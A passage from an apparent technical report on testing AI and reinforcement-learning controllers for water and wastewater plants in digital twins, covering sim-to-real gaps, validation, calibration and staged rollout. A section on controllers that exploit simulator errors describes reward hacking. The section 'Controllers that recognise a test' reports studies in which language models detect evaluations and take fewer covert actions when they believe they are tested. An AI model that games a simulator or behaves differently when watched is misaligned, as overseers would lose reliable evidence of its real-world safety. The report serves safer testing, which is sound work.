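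Simethy and colleagues then removed one component at a time and retrained the model. One component penalises the model in training if a single long prediction disagrees with two shorter ones joined end to end, and removing it raised the error at 1,000 steps by 11.7%. Another feeds the planned settings directly into the evolving state, and removing it raised the error by 11.0%. The third switches between three sub-models as the plant moves through its treatment phases, and removing it raised the error by 5.2%. At 100 steps, none of the three made much difference, so a developer who checked only short predictions could have discarded them all.

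Over the full 33 hours, CCSS-RS predicted ammonia, nitrate and oxygen better than a forecast of no change, but not suspended solids or nitrous oxide, a greenhouse gas. The main comparison used only periods with complete readings for all 1,000 steps, which were 4.4% of the candidates. The plant may have been running more smoothly than usual during those periods.

### Actions the plant has not taken

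The accuracy figures for Agtrup and Avedøre come from rollouts that replayed settings the plants had used. A new controller will choose other settings, and the records may not contain enough information to predict the effects of those settings.

Suppose that x is the amount by which ammonia exceeds its normal level and u is the extra air from the blowers, and that an hour later

xₙ₊₁ = a · xₙ + b · uₙ

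If the existing controller always sets u to half of x, the records show only that x becomes (a + 0.5b) times as large each hour. If this factor is 0.7, the values a = 0.9 and b = −0.4 fit the records perfectly, but so do a = 0.5 and b = +0.4, which would mean that extra air raises ammonia. The two models give identical predictions while the existing controller stays in charge. But if a new controller doubles the air, the first model predicts that the excess ammonia will fall to 50% of its current level in an hour, and the second predicts 90%.

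Ten more years of the same records would not settle which model is right. Operators would have to vary the air, at least slightly, for reasons unrelated to ammonia, or an engineer would have to build in the biological knowledge that b is negative.

Something similar may have happened with CCSS-RS. Simethy and colleagues raised and lowered the planned oxygen setpoint by 0.2 mg/l in two test periods. Raising it increased the predicted ammonia at the end of the rollout by 0.9 mg/l in one period and 1.4 mg/l in the other. Lowering it reduced the predicted ammonia by 1.9 and 2.3 mg/l. More oxygen normally helps the bacteria that remove ammonia, so one would expect the opposite effects. They point out that plants which switch their air on and off can respond in complicated ways. They also warn that the model learned associations from the records and that its responses are not evidence of cause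 and effect.

The odd result has at least two plausible explanations. Avedøre uses its ammonia readings to regulate treatment, so high setpoints and high ammonia may tend to occur together in the records, much as high coagulant doses and muddy water do at a drinking water works. The experiment also changed the setpoint while holding the blowers' airflow at its recorded values, whereas at a real plant the blowers would have to supply more air to reach a higher setpoint.

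A twin with this flaw could give a false-safe approval, meaning it predicts that an unsafe action is safe. It would also reward any controller that learned to cut the oxygen.

### Controllers that exploit the twin's errors

An optimiser picks the action with the best predicted result, but a prediction can be good because the action is good or because the twin is wrong about it. For example, an engineer might compare 100 pump schedules that would each actually cost €1,000 a day, using a twin whose estimate for each schedule is off by a random amount, typically €30. On average, the schedule that looks cheapest would appear to cost about €925, but a utility that adopted it would not get the €75 saving.

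Reinforcement learning makes this worse because training keeps adjusting the controller to raise the simulated reward. If the simulator contains a loophole, the controller has a good chance of finding it over thousands of attempts. For example, because simulated tanks in EPANET never overflow, a controller might learn that it can keep pumping into a full one without penalty.

Sonker, Farre Kaga and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks*, use the term "model exploitation" for cases where a controller does well in a learned simulator but fails on the real system. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that confines hot plasma for fusion research. To make exploitation harder, they trained 25 models on different samples of the same records and picked one at random for each simulated run. A controller then gains little from exploiting an error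 found in only one model. This doesn't help with errors that all 25 models share, such as a missing delay.

The Avedøre work also shows why a winning plan deserves extra suspicion. Simethy and colleagues used CCSS-RS to rank eight aeration plans by predicted ammonia (40% of the score), peak nitrous oxide (25%), departures from the desired oxygen range (20%) and difference from the plan the plant actually followed (15%). The winner smoothed out sudden changes in the setpoint, and its predicted ammonia was about a quarter of the actual plan's. It also differed from the actual plan nearly three times as much as any other candidate did.

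The smoother plan may well be better, but the model's errors are likely to be largest for plans unlike those in its records. A quarter of the score also came from nitrous oxide, which the model could not predict reliably over long rollouts. Simethy and colleagues propose using the ranking only to choose plans for closer study, which seems right.

### Delays, limits and faults missing from the simulation

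A twin can model the water accurately and still misrepresent the conditions a controller will operate under. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (Da, Turnau and colleagues, 2025) lists actions that take effect instantly and perfect measurements among the common simplifications in simulators.

Even a simple controller can fail because of a delay. Suppose chlorine is 0.1 mg/l too low, and every ten minutes a controller adjusts the dose by enough to remove 60% of the error it measures. If the reading is immediate, the error falls to 0.04 mg/l after ten minutes and 0.016 mg/l after twenty. If the sensor is half an hour downstream, the controller keeps raising the dose in response to old readings. Eighty minutes after the problem began, chlorine is 0.16 mg/l too high, and the swings continue to grow. Someone who tuned this controller in a twin without the delay would not have seen these swings.

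A twin can also mislead a test by leaving out sensor faults. If a chlorine sensor freezes at a low value, a controller that has only received correct readings may keep raising the dose. Tools such as DHALSIM can simulate some faults, but the tester has to decide which ones to include.

*Application of Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms in Optimizing Wastewater Treatment with Time Delays* (Mohammadi, Ortiz-Arroyo and colleagues, 2024) describes a reinforcement learning controller trained to dose the iron and aluminium salts that the Agtrup plant uses against phosphorus. The researchers trained one version with no delays, one with a constant delay and one with delays that varied at random. In their learned simulator, the version trained with random delays cut phosphorus emissions by 36% and the total cost of chemicals and phosphorus tax by 9%, compared with the plant's existing controller. The version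 trained without delays cost 70% more than the existing controller.

These gains were shown only in the simulator. The group did not have access to the existing controller, so they replayed its past doses. On the plant, that controller would use feedback to respond to a rise in phosphate, but the replayed doses could not respond to anything in the simulation. This probably made the existing controller look worse than it is.

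The new controller also spent 5.4 times as much on the iron salt, which may have pushed the simulator beyond the dosing patterns in its training data. The reported totals cover 720 steps, or one day. Training with delays is very likely a good idea, but a utility would need to test the 9% saving on the real plant before relying on it.

### What one-step accuracy can guarantee

A standard result in reinforcement learning, the simulation lemma, gives the largest possible difference between a controller's performance in a twin and on the plant. Let V be the controller's value on the plant, meaning the total reward it can expect to collect with later rewards discounted by γ at each step. Let V̂ be its value in the twin, which uses the same rewards. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, then

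|V − V̂| ≤ γε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the twin's largest one-step error over all states and actions, measured as the total variation distance between the twin's and the plant's probability distributions over what happens next. If ε is 0.01, then for any state and action, the probability of any outcome or set of outcomes differs between the twin and the plant by at most one percentage point.

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) reflects the number of steps at which the twin can go wrong, and the other reflects how long a mistake can affect later rewards. With γ = 0.99, the highest possible value is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Even a small ε of 0.01 gives a bound of 0.99 × 0.01 / 0.01² = 99. The guarantee therefore does not rule out that a controller scoring 99 in the twin would score 0 on the plant.

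A more careful calculation lowers the bound to about 50, because the twin and the plant can follow the same path with a probability of at least 99% at each step. The chance of a difference between them therefore takes at least 69 steps to reach one half. An uncertainty of 50 points out of 100 is still far too large to approve a controller. The lemma is more useful over short horizons. With γ = 0.9, the highest possible value is 10, and even the simpler bound is only 0.9.

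The lemma's bound is pessimistic because it covers the worst case, in which one wrong prediction can make the controller lose all its later rewards. Real treatment works often recover from small disturbances. Total variation can also exaggerate small errors in physical quantities. If a twin predicts with certainty that a tank will be at 2.990 metres and the real level is 2.991, the total variation distance is 1, the maximum, although the error is harmless. The bound can therefore be useless even for an excellent twin. To show that a twin is excellent, engineers need evidence that it is accurate over long rollouts and for new actions, as well as over one step.

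### Gaps measured on real equipment

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a controller's scores on the same measure in simulation and on the real system. Three experiments from 2026 tested simulation-trained controllers on physical equipment outside the water sector, with very different results.

Transfer from simulation failed almost completely in a benchmark for connected devices. In *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues (2026) trained a standard reinforcement learning controller to play the video game Breakout. On a scale where random play scores 0 and an average human scores 1, it reached 11.6 in simulation. When it had to watch the game through a camera and play through an emulated keyboard, its score fell to 0.02. The camera alone was enough to cause the drop, even though its picture was only a little darker, blurrier and more distorted than the original.

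A controller trained directly on the physical set-up scored 0.49, so the task was possible there. But its score also dropped to 0.02 when Zhou and colleagues moved the cropped camera picture up by five pixels.

Sonker and colleagues trained their models on about 18,000 past runs of the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego, then used the resulting controller to adjust how fast different parts of the plasma rotate. In the one real run they report, the rotation broadly followed the changing targets but was consistently offset from them, with a jump near the core that they could not explain. The controller tracked the targets noticeably better in simulation.

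They attribute the gap mainly to the measurements. The simulation used smooth estimates that are available only after a run, while the live estimates were noisy. Their models also left out actuator delays, so the effects of each action appeared more clearly in simulation than on the machine.

Transfer mostly worked for a small boat that collects floating waste. Batista, Aravecchia and Pradalier (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception*, trained its controller in one simulator and tested it in another with independently written physics, which makes it harder for a controller to profit from the quirks of either. They then ran 210 simulated trials and 210 matching trials on the water, with 15 targets under each of 14 conditions. A trial counted as a success if the boat passed within 15 centimetres of its target. Some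 of the results were as follows, with energy as total thruster effort per metre:

| Condition | Success in simulation | Success on the water | Energy in simulation | Energy on the water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100% | 100% | 32.5 | 32.9 |
| Position data 0.1 seconds late | 100% | 100% | 31.3 | 32.9 |
| Extra load, off centre | 100% | 100% | 35.6 | 41.0 |
| Right thruster at half strength | 100% | 93% | 52.2 | 53.1 |
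| Thruster rate limit missing from training | 93% | 73% | 58.5 | 64.4 |
| Rate limit missing and position data late | 67% | 60% | 60.4 | 64.0 |

The rate limit comes from a microcontroller in the boat that stops the thrusters from changing speed too quickly. Its code is proprietary, like the code in many PLCs, and the team discovered the limit by measuring the signals sent to the motors. A controller trained without the limit made the boat swing from side to side and used almost twice the energy. Simulated trials of this controller showed most of the same loss in performance, so a good test simulator can catch a mistake in the training simulator if somebody knows about the limit and includes it.

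The matched trials used simulated camera detections even on the water, which removed the kind of problem that made the Breakout controller fail. In five further trials with the real camera, the boat collected 35 of 40 bottles without help. The other five drifted out of the search area.

The main difference between the three experiments seems to be how closely training matched the signals and equipment in real use. The Breakout controller had not trained on camera images. The tokamak controller had trained with some added noise, but not with live measurements or actuator delays. The boat's controller received accurate positions in both training and use, and had trained with the measured behaviour of its thrusters. The tasks differ in many other ways, so three cases can't prove this explanation. The boat trials provide stronger evidence because they isolate one factor. Leaving out the rate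 limit cut success on the water from 100% to 73%.

A pump controller resembles the boat more than the video game, since it works from a modest number of pressures, flows and levels. Biological treatment is harder because the effects of a change in sludge may take days to appear, whereas the boat gets a new position many times a second and can quickly correct a small error. Engineers also can't measure the condition of the bacteria as directly as the thrust of a motor.

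### Randomising the simulator

A common remedy is to train the controller in many versions of the simulator, each with different parameters. A controller that works in all of them is less likely to depend on an error in any one. Batista and colleagues varied thruster strength by up to 10%, shifted the boat's centre of mass, and added sensor noise and random pushes that imitated wind and currents. They kept the boat's drag fixed at its measured values to avoid making training unnecessarily broad.

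Wider ranges can make the controller waste electricity. The 1,000-metre pipe from the previous section loses 3.3 metres of head if it is smooth (C = 130). If training includes pipes as rough as C = 65, the controller has to allow for a loss of about 12 metres, and it may then keep the pressure almost 9 metres higher than a smooth pipe needs. Da and colleagues add that randomising too heavily can make training unstable, and some researchers start with a narrow range and widen it as the controller improves.

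A controller that performs well across a wide range of simulated conditions can still perform poorly on the real machine. Kawachi (2025), in *Quantifying and Visualizing Sim-to-Real Gaps*, trained controllers for a two-wheeled balancing robot while varying its mass, dimensions and friction, mostly between half and twice their normal values. The controller trained only in this way settled faster in simulation than the alternatives, but oscillated on the real robot. Heavier robots were easier to balance in the simulation, and training had favoured them. The controller performed best at a mass of about 2 kg, although the real robot weighs about 0.4 kg and the masses used in training never exceeded 0.8 kg.

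Kawachi got better results by also measuring how strongly the real robot could respond to errors without becoming unstable, and penalising controllers that departed from those measurements. The improved controller settled about as fast on the robot as in simulation. But it did no better than a well-tuned conventional controller, and the experiment covered only one robot.

Randomisation also can't add something the simulator lacks, such as a PLC's hidden limit or a valve that someone forgot to reopen. When the uncertainty is about parameters, it is better to vary them in combinations that fit the plant's records than to vary each one separately. Otherwise, much of the training will use simulated plants that don't match those records.

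### Controllers that recognise a test

A controller built on a large language model may also recognise that it is being tested and act differently. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model at the time, scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, found that models took fewer covert actions when they wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested.

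Neither study used a water twin, but sensors that never fail, repeated dates or a storm that arrives on schedule could easily reveal that a twin is a simulation. More realistic data would remove some of these clues, but it would not be enough if the AI model could also detect that its commands never reach a real pump.

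## How to measure whether a twin is faithful enough

Engineers need to say what they will use a twin for before they measure its fidelity, because a twin can be accurate enough for one purpose but not for another. An error of half a metre in a tank level hardly matters when a utility is comparing the electricity bills from two pump schedules, but it may lead to a wrong prediction about whether a controller will let the tank overflow.

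*Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins* (Mertens and Denil, 2025) explains that, under the Society for Computer Simulation's definition, a model is valid only for an intended purpose, within a stated range of conditions, and to an accuracy that its users have chosen. A twin validated for pump scheduling in dry weather therefore needs a new assessment before anyone relies on it for storms.

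### Verification, validation and uncertainty

Verification checks that the software solves its equations accurately, and validation checks that the results agree with reality. Uncertainty quantification estimates how far errors from different sources could shift a prediction.

Verification needs no data from the plant. An engineer can check, for example, that the level in a simulated 500 m² tank rises by 7.2 centimetres in an hour when inflow exceeds outflow by 0.01 m³/s. The engineer can also halve the time step and run the simulation again. If the results change noticeably, the original step was too long. *Calibration Guidelines for Water Distribution System Modeling* (1999), written by a committee of the American Water Works Association, warns that a long step can miss rapid changes in a small tank even if the simulated and measured levels agree at every step.

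A twin can pass all these checks and still misrepresent the plant. For example, its map may show two pipes as connected when one passes over the other. Only measurements or a site visit can reveal this kind of error.

Uncertainty matters most when a prediction is close to a limit. The 1,000-metre pipe in the earlier examples loses 2.1 metres more head if its roughness coefficient C is 100 than if it is 130. Suppose the utility knows only that C is between these values, and the twin, using 130, predicts a downstream pressure of 21 metres. The real pressure could be as low as 18.9 metres. If the permitted minimum is 20 metres, the controller could breach it even though the twin's single prediction is above it.

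### Comparing the twin with the plant

*A Lightweight, Open-Source Network Digital Twin Blueprint for IoT-Edge Environments* (do Amaral and Sofia, 2026) describes a validation procedure for computer networks that would also suit a water utility. The first step is to choose the quantities that matter and set a tolerance for each. For a pump controller, the quantities might be the lowest pressure in each district, the tank levels and the electricity used. Each tolerance should depend on the decision the twin will inform. If a controller is meant to keep pressure 3 metres above the minimum, a twin that can overestimate pressure by 4 metres can't show that the controller will succeed.

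The next step is a paired test, which applies the same commands to the plant and the twin over the same period. Without pairing, a change in demand or weather can look like an error in the twin. The test is more informative if operators make a deliberate change, such as raising a pump's speed by a known amount one night. Measurements used to calibrate the twin can't also be used to validate it.

Engineers should also decide in advance which results they will discard, and apply the same rules to the real system and the twin. In a case study, do Amaral and Sofia compared a small Wi-Fi network with its twin. The average share of data lost was 8.49% on the real network and 8.50% in the twin, after they excluded five sessions in which the twin lost all the data in one of the tests. With those sessions included, the twin's average was 15.0%.

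Averages can also hide large differences in the extremes. To compare the whole distribution, do Amaral and Sofia calculate a percentile error:

E_p = (Q_twin − Q_plant) / Q_plant

The median round-trip time for a message was 22.3 milliseconds on the real network and 22.7 in the twin, an error of 2%. The 95th percentile, the value below which 95% of the measurements fall, was 232.6 milliseconds on the real network and 26.8 in the twin, so the twin was 88% too low. The two sets of measurements came from different weeks, and conditions on the real network varied from day to day, which may explain part of this gap. But the twin's software could not generate the real network's occasional delays of several seconds.

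Limits on pressure and water quality concern extremes, so a water twin's extreme values need to be compared with the real system's. That comparison requires enough data, because a month of hourly readings contains 720 values and only about seven lie beyond the 99th percentile.

### Calibration criteria for pipe networks

The AWWA committee wrote its guidelines because American modellers had not agreed on when a model is calibrated well enough. It proposed criteria that depend on the model's use, with closer agreement between model and measurements for daily operations than for long-range planning. It offered these criteria for discussion rather than as standards.

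Autodesk, which sells software for modelling pipe networks, gives rules of thumb for simulations of 24 to 48 hours. In most cases, it says, simulated head should be within 5 to 10 feet (1.5 to 3.0 metres) of field measurements, and tank levels within 3 to 6 feet (0.9 to 1.8 metres). Modellers also compare simulated flows and pump run times with known values.

These goals are too loose for testing many controllers. The difference between the smooth and the corroded pipe, 2.1 metres of head, falls within the wider limit. In the tank with the faulty outlet meter, the simulated level drifted by 1.1 metres a day, so that twin would pass a 24-hour check against the 1.8-metre limit but fail a 48-hour check.

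A close match can also come from errors that cancel out. *Case Study: Pipe Network Model Calibration Issues* (1986) describes a network whose model could appear calibrated with values of the Hazen-Williams roughness coefficient, C, that differed by a factor of three, as long as errors in other inputs compensated. A threefold change in C changes the calculated head loss at a given flow by a factor of almost eight.

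### Why normal operation is a weak test

The Australian utility Unitywater checked its model against reservoir levels, pump operation and pressures at critical points on a day of high demand. According to *Performance Under Stress* (2017), discrepancies remained, especially in older districts such as Redcliffe, where deposits had built up inside unlined cast-iron fittings. The resulting head losses often showed only at high flows.

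The head loss at a partly blocked fitting grows roughly with the square of the flow. Nobody would notice a loss of 0.3 metres at 10 litres per second if the tolerance is 1.5 metres. At 50 litres per second, which a burst or a fire could easily draw, the loss is 7.5 metres. A twin that omits the blockage would match the sensors within tolerance every day until the emergency, then predict far too much pressure.

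Opening hydrants to create high flows can expose this kind of error. Walski advises in *Model Calibration Data* that a model which agrees with field data at both high and low flows deserves confidence for the flows in between. That confidence doesn't extend to flows outside the range, or to a controller that starts several pumps at once and reverses the flow in a main. Wastewater treatment has sharper thresholds, and a twin validated only at normal oxygen levels might miss the jump in ammonia when oxygen runs short.

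For each kind of unusual event, a utility can check the twin against a past case that it kept out of calibration, or against a safe partial test, such as a planned pump shutdown. If neither is possible, it should record that the twin is unvalidated for that event, even if the twin agrees well with measurements on ordinary days.

### Scoring a twin by its effect on controllers

A long list of pressure and flow errors doesn't show which ones would cause a controller to make bad decisions. For example, one twin might predict tank levels to within a centimetre but let a pump run dry without consequences, while another is off by 10 centimetres but includes the cut-off that protects the pump. The first twin would score better on the usual accuracy measure, but a controller trained in it could learn to empty the tank.

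Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *Toward Trustworthy Digital Twins in AI Agent-based Wireless Network Optimization*, use a score based on the task instead. It measures how far the long-term reward could differ if a controller took the same actions in the twin and the real system. They call it the digital-twin bisimulation metric. The standard formula for a metric of this kind, written for a plant in state s and a twin in state ŝ, is

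d(s, ŝ) = maxₐ [ |R(s, a) − R̂(ŝ, a)| + γ · W(P, P̂) ]

R and R̂ are the immediate rewards for action a in the plant and the twin, P and P̂ are the probabilities of the possible next states, and γ is the discount on later rewards. W, the Wasserstein distance, is the smallest average distance the twin's predicted outcomes would have to move to match the plant's. W uses d itself to measure the distance between states, so two states are close if they lead to similar rewards.

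For example, suppose the twin's reward is wrong by 0.02 at every step but its states otherwise follow the plant's. Then d = 0.02 + γd, which gives d = 0.02/(1 − γ), or 2 when γ is 0.99. The highest possible total reward is then 100, so the twin's score for a controller would be off by at most 2% of that. A tank level that is wrong by a millimetre barely affects d, but it could count as a total mismatch under the simulation lemma in the previous section. Tao and colleagues also bound how much performance a controller can lose when it moves from the twin to the real system, by adding the mismatch to any shortfall left over from training.

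They tested the score on a real wireless network with one base station and three devices: a surveillance camera, a gaming laptop and a livestreaming smartphone. At each step, a reinforcement learning controller divided the radio capacity between the devices to maximise a weighted total of the data they sent. They built 100 twins from 36 hours of recordings, varying settings such as the size of the neural networks and the amount of training. For each twin, they calculated the mismatch and the error in predicting the devices' traffic one step ahead. Then they trained a controller in each twin and ran all 100 controllers on the real network.

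The worst results steadily improved as the mismatch fell. One-step prediction error was much less closely related to performance, and several twins with low prediction error produced poor controllers. A high mismatch didn't always lead to a bad controller, because a poor twin can produce a good one by luck.

Training controllers only in the five twins with the lowest mismatch scores gave a result comparable to the best of all 100. It cut the amount of training by 95% and the performance lost while trying out inferior controllers by more than 97%. Choosing twins at random, by prediction error, or by the reward that controllers earned in simulation was less reliable.

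This is good evidence against selecting a twin by one-step accuracy, but the experiment didn't test error over a long rollout, which would have been a stronger alternative. The researchers tuned the reward so that it changed smoothly and all three devices contributed about equally. A water controller, by contrast, has hard limits, such as a minimum pressure, where a small error in the twin can have a large effect on the reward.

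Collecting the data may be the biggest obstacle for water systems. Tao and colleagues argue that records from the existing controller are enough, because the network's response to an action doesn't depend on who chose it. That premise is true, but the formula takes the maximum over all actions, and a utility's records cover only the actions its operators took. Thirty-six hours is also very short for a wastewater plant whose sludge stays in the tanks for nine days.

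The method is also hard to compute because the work grows with the square of the number of states. Ten tanks with ten possible levels each give 10 billion combinations, so a utility would have to merge similar states first. A utility also couldn't confirm the method by running 100 experimental controllers on its customers' water supply.

### Putting an error rate on the twin's approvals

*OpenTwin* (Zhang, Hossen and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the twin's recent errors to determine how cautious the twin must be. The system is for mobile networks in which apps from outside developers can control the base stations. It first estimates simulator settings that would reproduce the network's measurements. It then continuously corrects the simulator's output by blending two filters, giving more weight to whichever has recently been more accurate.

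In a simulation-based test with seven network sizes, this continuous correction reduced the simulator's median error from 14.4–34.9% to 2.7–6.5%. At most sizes, the corrected twin matched the target network at least as closely as two runs of the same simulator with different random numbers matched each other.

A twin can match measurements more closely even when most of its settings become less accurate. When Zhang and colleagues searched for settings that fit the measurements better, the error fell from 18.9% to 10.3%, but only about four of the eleven numerical settings moved towards their true values, while the rest moved away.

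OpenTwin therefore has a separate check, called a conformal fidelity gate. The software predicts the result of a proposed action, puts a range around the prediction based on past errors, and approves the action only if the whole range is safe. Suppose a water twin with such a gate predicts a pressure of 23 metres, and the minimum safe pressure is 20 metres. With a range of 10% either way, the lowest plausible pressure is 20.7 metres, so the gate approves the action. With a range of 15%, it is 19.6 metres, so the gate rejects the action.

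After each decision, the gate adjusts the width q of the range:

new q = max(0, q + η · (miss − α))

Here miss is 1 if the real result fell outside the range and 0 if it didn't, α is the error rate the operator will accept, and η sets how fast the range adjusts. If α is 0.1 and η is 0.5, a miss widens the range by 0.45 percentage points and a result inside the range narrows it by 0.05. The width therefore settles where about one result in ten is a miss. An approved action can turn out unsafe only if the result falls outside the range, so false-safe approvals can't outnumber misses.

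This guarantee holds even if the twin is poor or conditions change. A poor twin needs a wide range, so the gate rejects almost every action. But the guarantee covers all decisions, not just approved actions. If the gate approved one action in ten, an α of 0.1 would in principle allow every approval to be wrong.

It also applies only in the long run. The excess over α can be as large as (B + η)/(ηT), where B is the largest error score and T is the number of decisions. If B is 100 and η is 0.5, this limit falls below one percentage point after about 20,000 decisions, which takes more than two years at one decision an hour.

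Zhang and colleagues' tests went much better than this worst case. With α at 0.05, the false-approval rate in the worst scenario with changing conditions was 0.0016. In a separate set of 210 runs with α at 0.30, the gate approved 47% of the safe actions and captured 40% of the achievable energy saving. About one in 13 approved actions was unsafe, which might be acceptable for a phone network but not for drinking water.

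Stricter limits on the error rate require more calibration data. The gate can't certify an error rate below 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration periods under normal conditions, so certifying a rate of one in 1,000 would take at least 999 periods.

### The assurance case for UK airspace

A single score can't cover everything that might be wrong with a twin. Safety engineers often use an assurance case, a written argument that breaks a general claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) presents a draft assurance case for a twin of the airspace that the London Area Control Centre manages. The Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and the air traffic company NATS are developing the twin to train and test AI air traffic controllers.

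The main claim is that the twin has "sufficient fidelity and accuracy for its intended uses". Eleven narrower claims support it, in four groups. Each group depends on the one before, which helps the team find where an error entered. A water utility could divide the argument in much the same way:

| Part of the twin | Comparison for the airspace | Possible comparison for a pipe network |
|---|---|---|
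| Data pipeline | Processed radar, weather and flight data against the real world | Cleaned SCADA data against independent meter readings |
| Virtual environment | Replayed flights against the processed data | Replayed flows and levels against the cleaned data |
| Predictor | Predicted flights against replayed flights | Predicted pressures and levels against the replay |
| AI controllers | Their results and explanations against standards for human controllers | Their results against the limits and standards that operators must meet |

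*A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of whether a twin could reproduce 31 exercises from the NATS training college. Trainees had completed each exercise 32 times on the college's own simulator. The researchers gave the twin the same instructions at the same moments and compared the aircraft's positions in the twin and the simulator every six seconds. Instructors had suggested that errors below 500 feet vertically and 2.5 nautical miles horizontally would make almost no difference to the conflicts between aircraft. The average error was well below both limits in all 31 exercises.

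Setting the tolerance by its effect on the task is a good idea that water engineers could copy. The evidence is limited, though, because it comes from comparing one simulator with another, and an average over all aircraft and moments could hide a large error in one aircraft's position.

Pepper and colleagues compared the twin with the standard industry model on a week of real flights. For descending Boeing 737-800s, the twin's average error was 27% lower for airspeed and 44% lower for rate of descent. But that week began on 1 July 2019, and Keane and colleagues say the predictor was trained on data from July to September 2019. Some of the test flights may therefore have been in the training data.

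The team also checked whether simulated descents varied as much as real ones. The Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real distributions of descent times was 31.8 seconds, and the largest gap between their cumulative curves was 0.158 on a scale from 0 to 1. The team hasn't set a pass mark for either measure, so for now both are most useful for comparing versions of the twin.

Keane and colleagues' paper is a plan for gathering the evidence they still need, and they don't claim that the twin has passed. They leave safety, security and much of the validation of live data to later work. They also leave open whether anyone can assess the twin separately from the AI controllers that use it, since the two together might behave in ways that neither does alone. For example, a controller might learn to exploit the twin's errors.

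### Detecting when the twin no longer matches

Plants change, so a validation result can go out of date. Mertens and Denil propose repeating the comparison during normal operation. Their software simulates a recorded period using the same commands and calculates the error against the records. They built it for a miniature harbour crane, where each movement of a container served as one experiment. A treatment works runs continuously, so its engineers would compare fixed periods instead, such as the last six hours.

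If the error exceeds a threshold, the software recalibrates the twin. If the error remains, the plant's structure has probably changed, and someone has to find a different model. A valve left closed by a repair crew is one such change, although recalibrating pipe roughness can sometimes hide it.

The choice of error measure affects what the monitor detects. Relative error, for example, is misleading when the measured value is near zero. If the twin predicts a flow of 0.2 litres per second in a pipe at night and the meter reads 0.1, the error is 100% of the reading but makes no practical difference. Mertens and Denil suggest introducing simulated faults of different sizes to see how much each measure changes, although this works only for faults that somebody can foresee.

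Frequent checks also produce false alarms. Zhang and colleagues simulated 5,000 readings with no change in the network, and a standard statistical test applied after every reading raised at least one false alarm in 51% of cases. Their own detector did so in 2.3%. It accumulates evidence by multiplying a running total after each reading by

exp(δz − δ²/2)

where z is the latest error, measured in standard deviations above its normal average, and δ is the size of change it is looking for. If δ is 1 and the errors really have risen by one standard deviation, the total grows by a factor of about 1.65 per reading and passes 1,000 after 14 readings. If nothing has changed, it tends to shrink. The actual detector combines several values of δ, since nobody knows the size of a change in advance.

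In a test on real 5G software with an emulated radio link, this detector caught five of eight deliberate changes in traffic, each within one reading, and also an unplanned failure. One missed change came while the twin was already being reset. The other two raised no alarm because the continuous correction had absorbed them. That was fine for tracking traffic, but a water utility should monitor the size of the corrections as well as the remaining error, because the corrections could hide a growing leak.

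### How much detail to include

Engineers disagree about whether a more detailed twin is a better one. Mertens and Denil quote an aerospace definition that calls for an "ultra-realistic" simulation built on the best available physical models, but they prefer the models most appropriate to the twin's purpose. Water engineers similarly disagree about whether to include every pipe or only the larger ones. The AWWA committee considered simplified networks accurate when properly calibrated, but admitted that the effects of simplification on calibration were mostly unknown. It also warned that small pipes in a dense grid can together carry a lot of water.

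A detailed model is most justified when a simple one leaves out an effect the controller could trigger, such as a tank overflowing or a PLC limiting a valve, because calibration cannot add the missing effect.

But each added part brings more parameters to estimate. The Modena network has 317 pipes and 27 sensors in the tests, so one set of readings can't determine the roughness of every pipe. Some parameters have no effect on the recorded data. OpenTwin's estimates of the size of a data buffer were wrong by more than 100% on average because the buffer never came close to filling up. Similarly, a utility's records don't show the overflow level of a tank that has never been full. An engineer should measure that level on site, since a new controller might be the first to reach it.

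Detail also slows down testing. The London twin runs about 10 times faster than real time for the whole area, so simulating a year takes about 36 days. The simplest scenarios run up to 200 times faster than real time, which cuts that to less than two days. OpenTwin's full simulator needed about two minutes to simulate eight seconds of a small mobile network, and its developers estimate that doubling both the base stations and the phones makes it about 4.4 times slower. A simpler twin may allow much more thorough training for a reinforcement learning controller that needs thousands of attempts.

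Tao and colleagues suggest building versions with different levels of detail and using the coarsest one that doesn't noticeably increase the mismatch. A utility could do this more simply by running the same controllers in a twin with every pipe and in one with only the larger mains. If both versions rank the controllers the same way and show the same violations of the limits, the smaller twin is good enough for most of the training. The utility can keep the detailed one for the final tests, where a few slow runs are acceptable.

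## Trialling a new or updated controller before it takes over

A controller that has run well for a year can become unsafe after an update. Retraining it on newer data or changing the penalty for low pressure could alter how it behaves in a storm. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends moving from offline tests and simulator stress tests to replay in a digital twin, then to shadow mode and a limited live trial. The new version takes over fully only after staff have tested the monitoring and the procedure for switching back to the old version. A water utility can follow much the same order. Each step finds different mistakes, so success in one doesn't make it safe to skip the one before it.

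### Recording the versions

Engineers first need to record exactly which controller code, trained model, setpoints and limits they are testing. They also need to record the twin's model, the date of its last calibration and the demand forecast.

Without these records, a change in the twin can look like a change in the controller. Suppose the utility tests the old version, recalibrates the 1,000-metre pipe from the earlier examples from C = 130 to C = 100, and then tests the new version. At the same flow, the recalibration lowers the simulated pressure by 2.1 metres, which makes the new version look worse. The utility should therefore run the old version again in the recalibrated twin. Utilities with learned simulators will have to do this regularly, since Simethy and colleagues expect theirs to need periodic retraining or continuous adjustment as the plant changes.

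Good records also prevent engineers from installing a different file from the one that passed the tests, a mistake that no simulation can find. Engineers can record the file's checksum, a short code calculated from the whole file, before the tests and check that it still matches on the day of installation.

### Replaying past periods

In the simplest kind of replay, engineers feed recorded sensor readings to the new version and compare its commands with those the plant received. This takes little computing, so it can cover years of operation. It can expose crashes, mixed-up units and commands outside the permitted range. The records also contain gaps, readings from frozen sensors and other odd values, many of which nobody would think to simulate.

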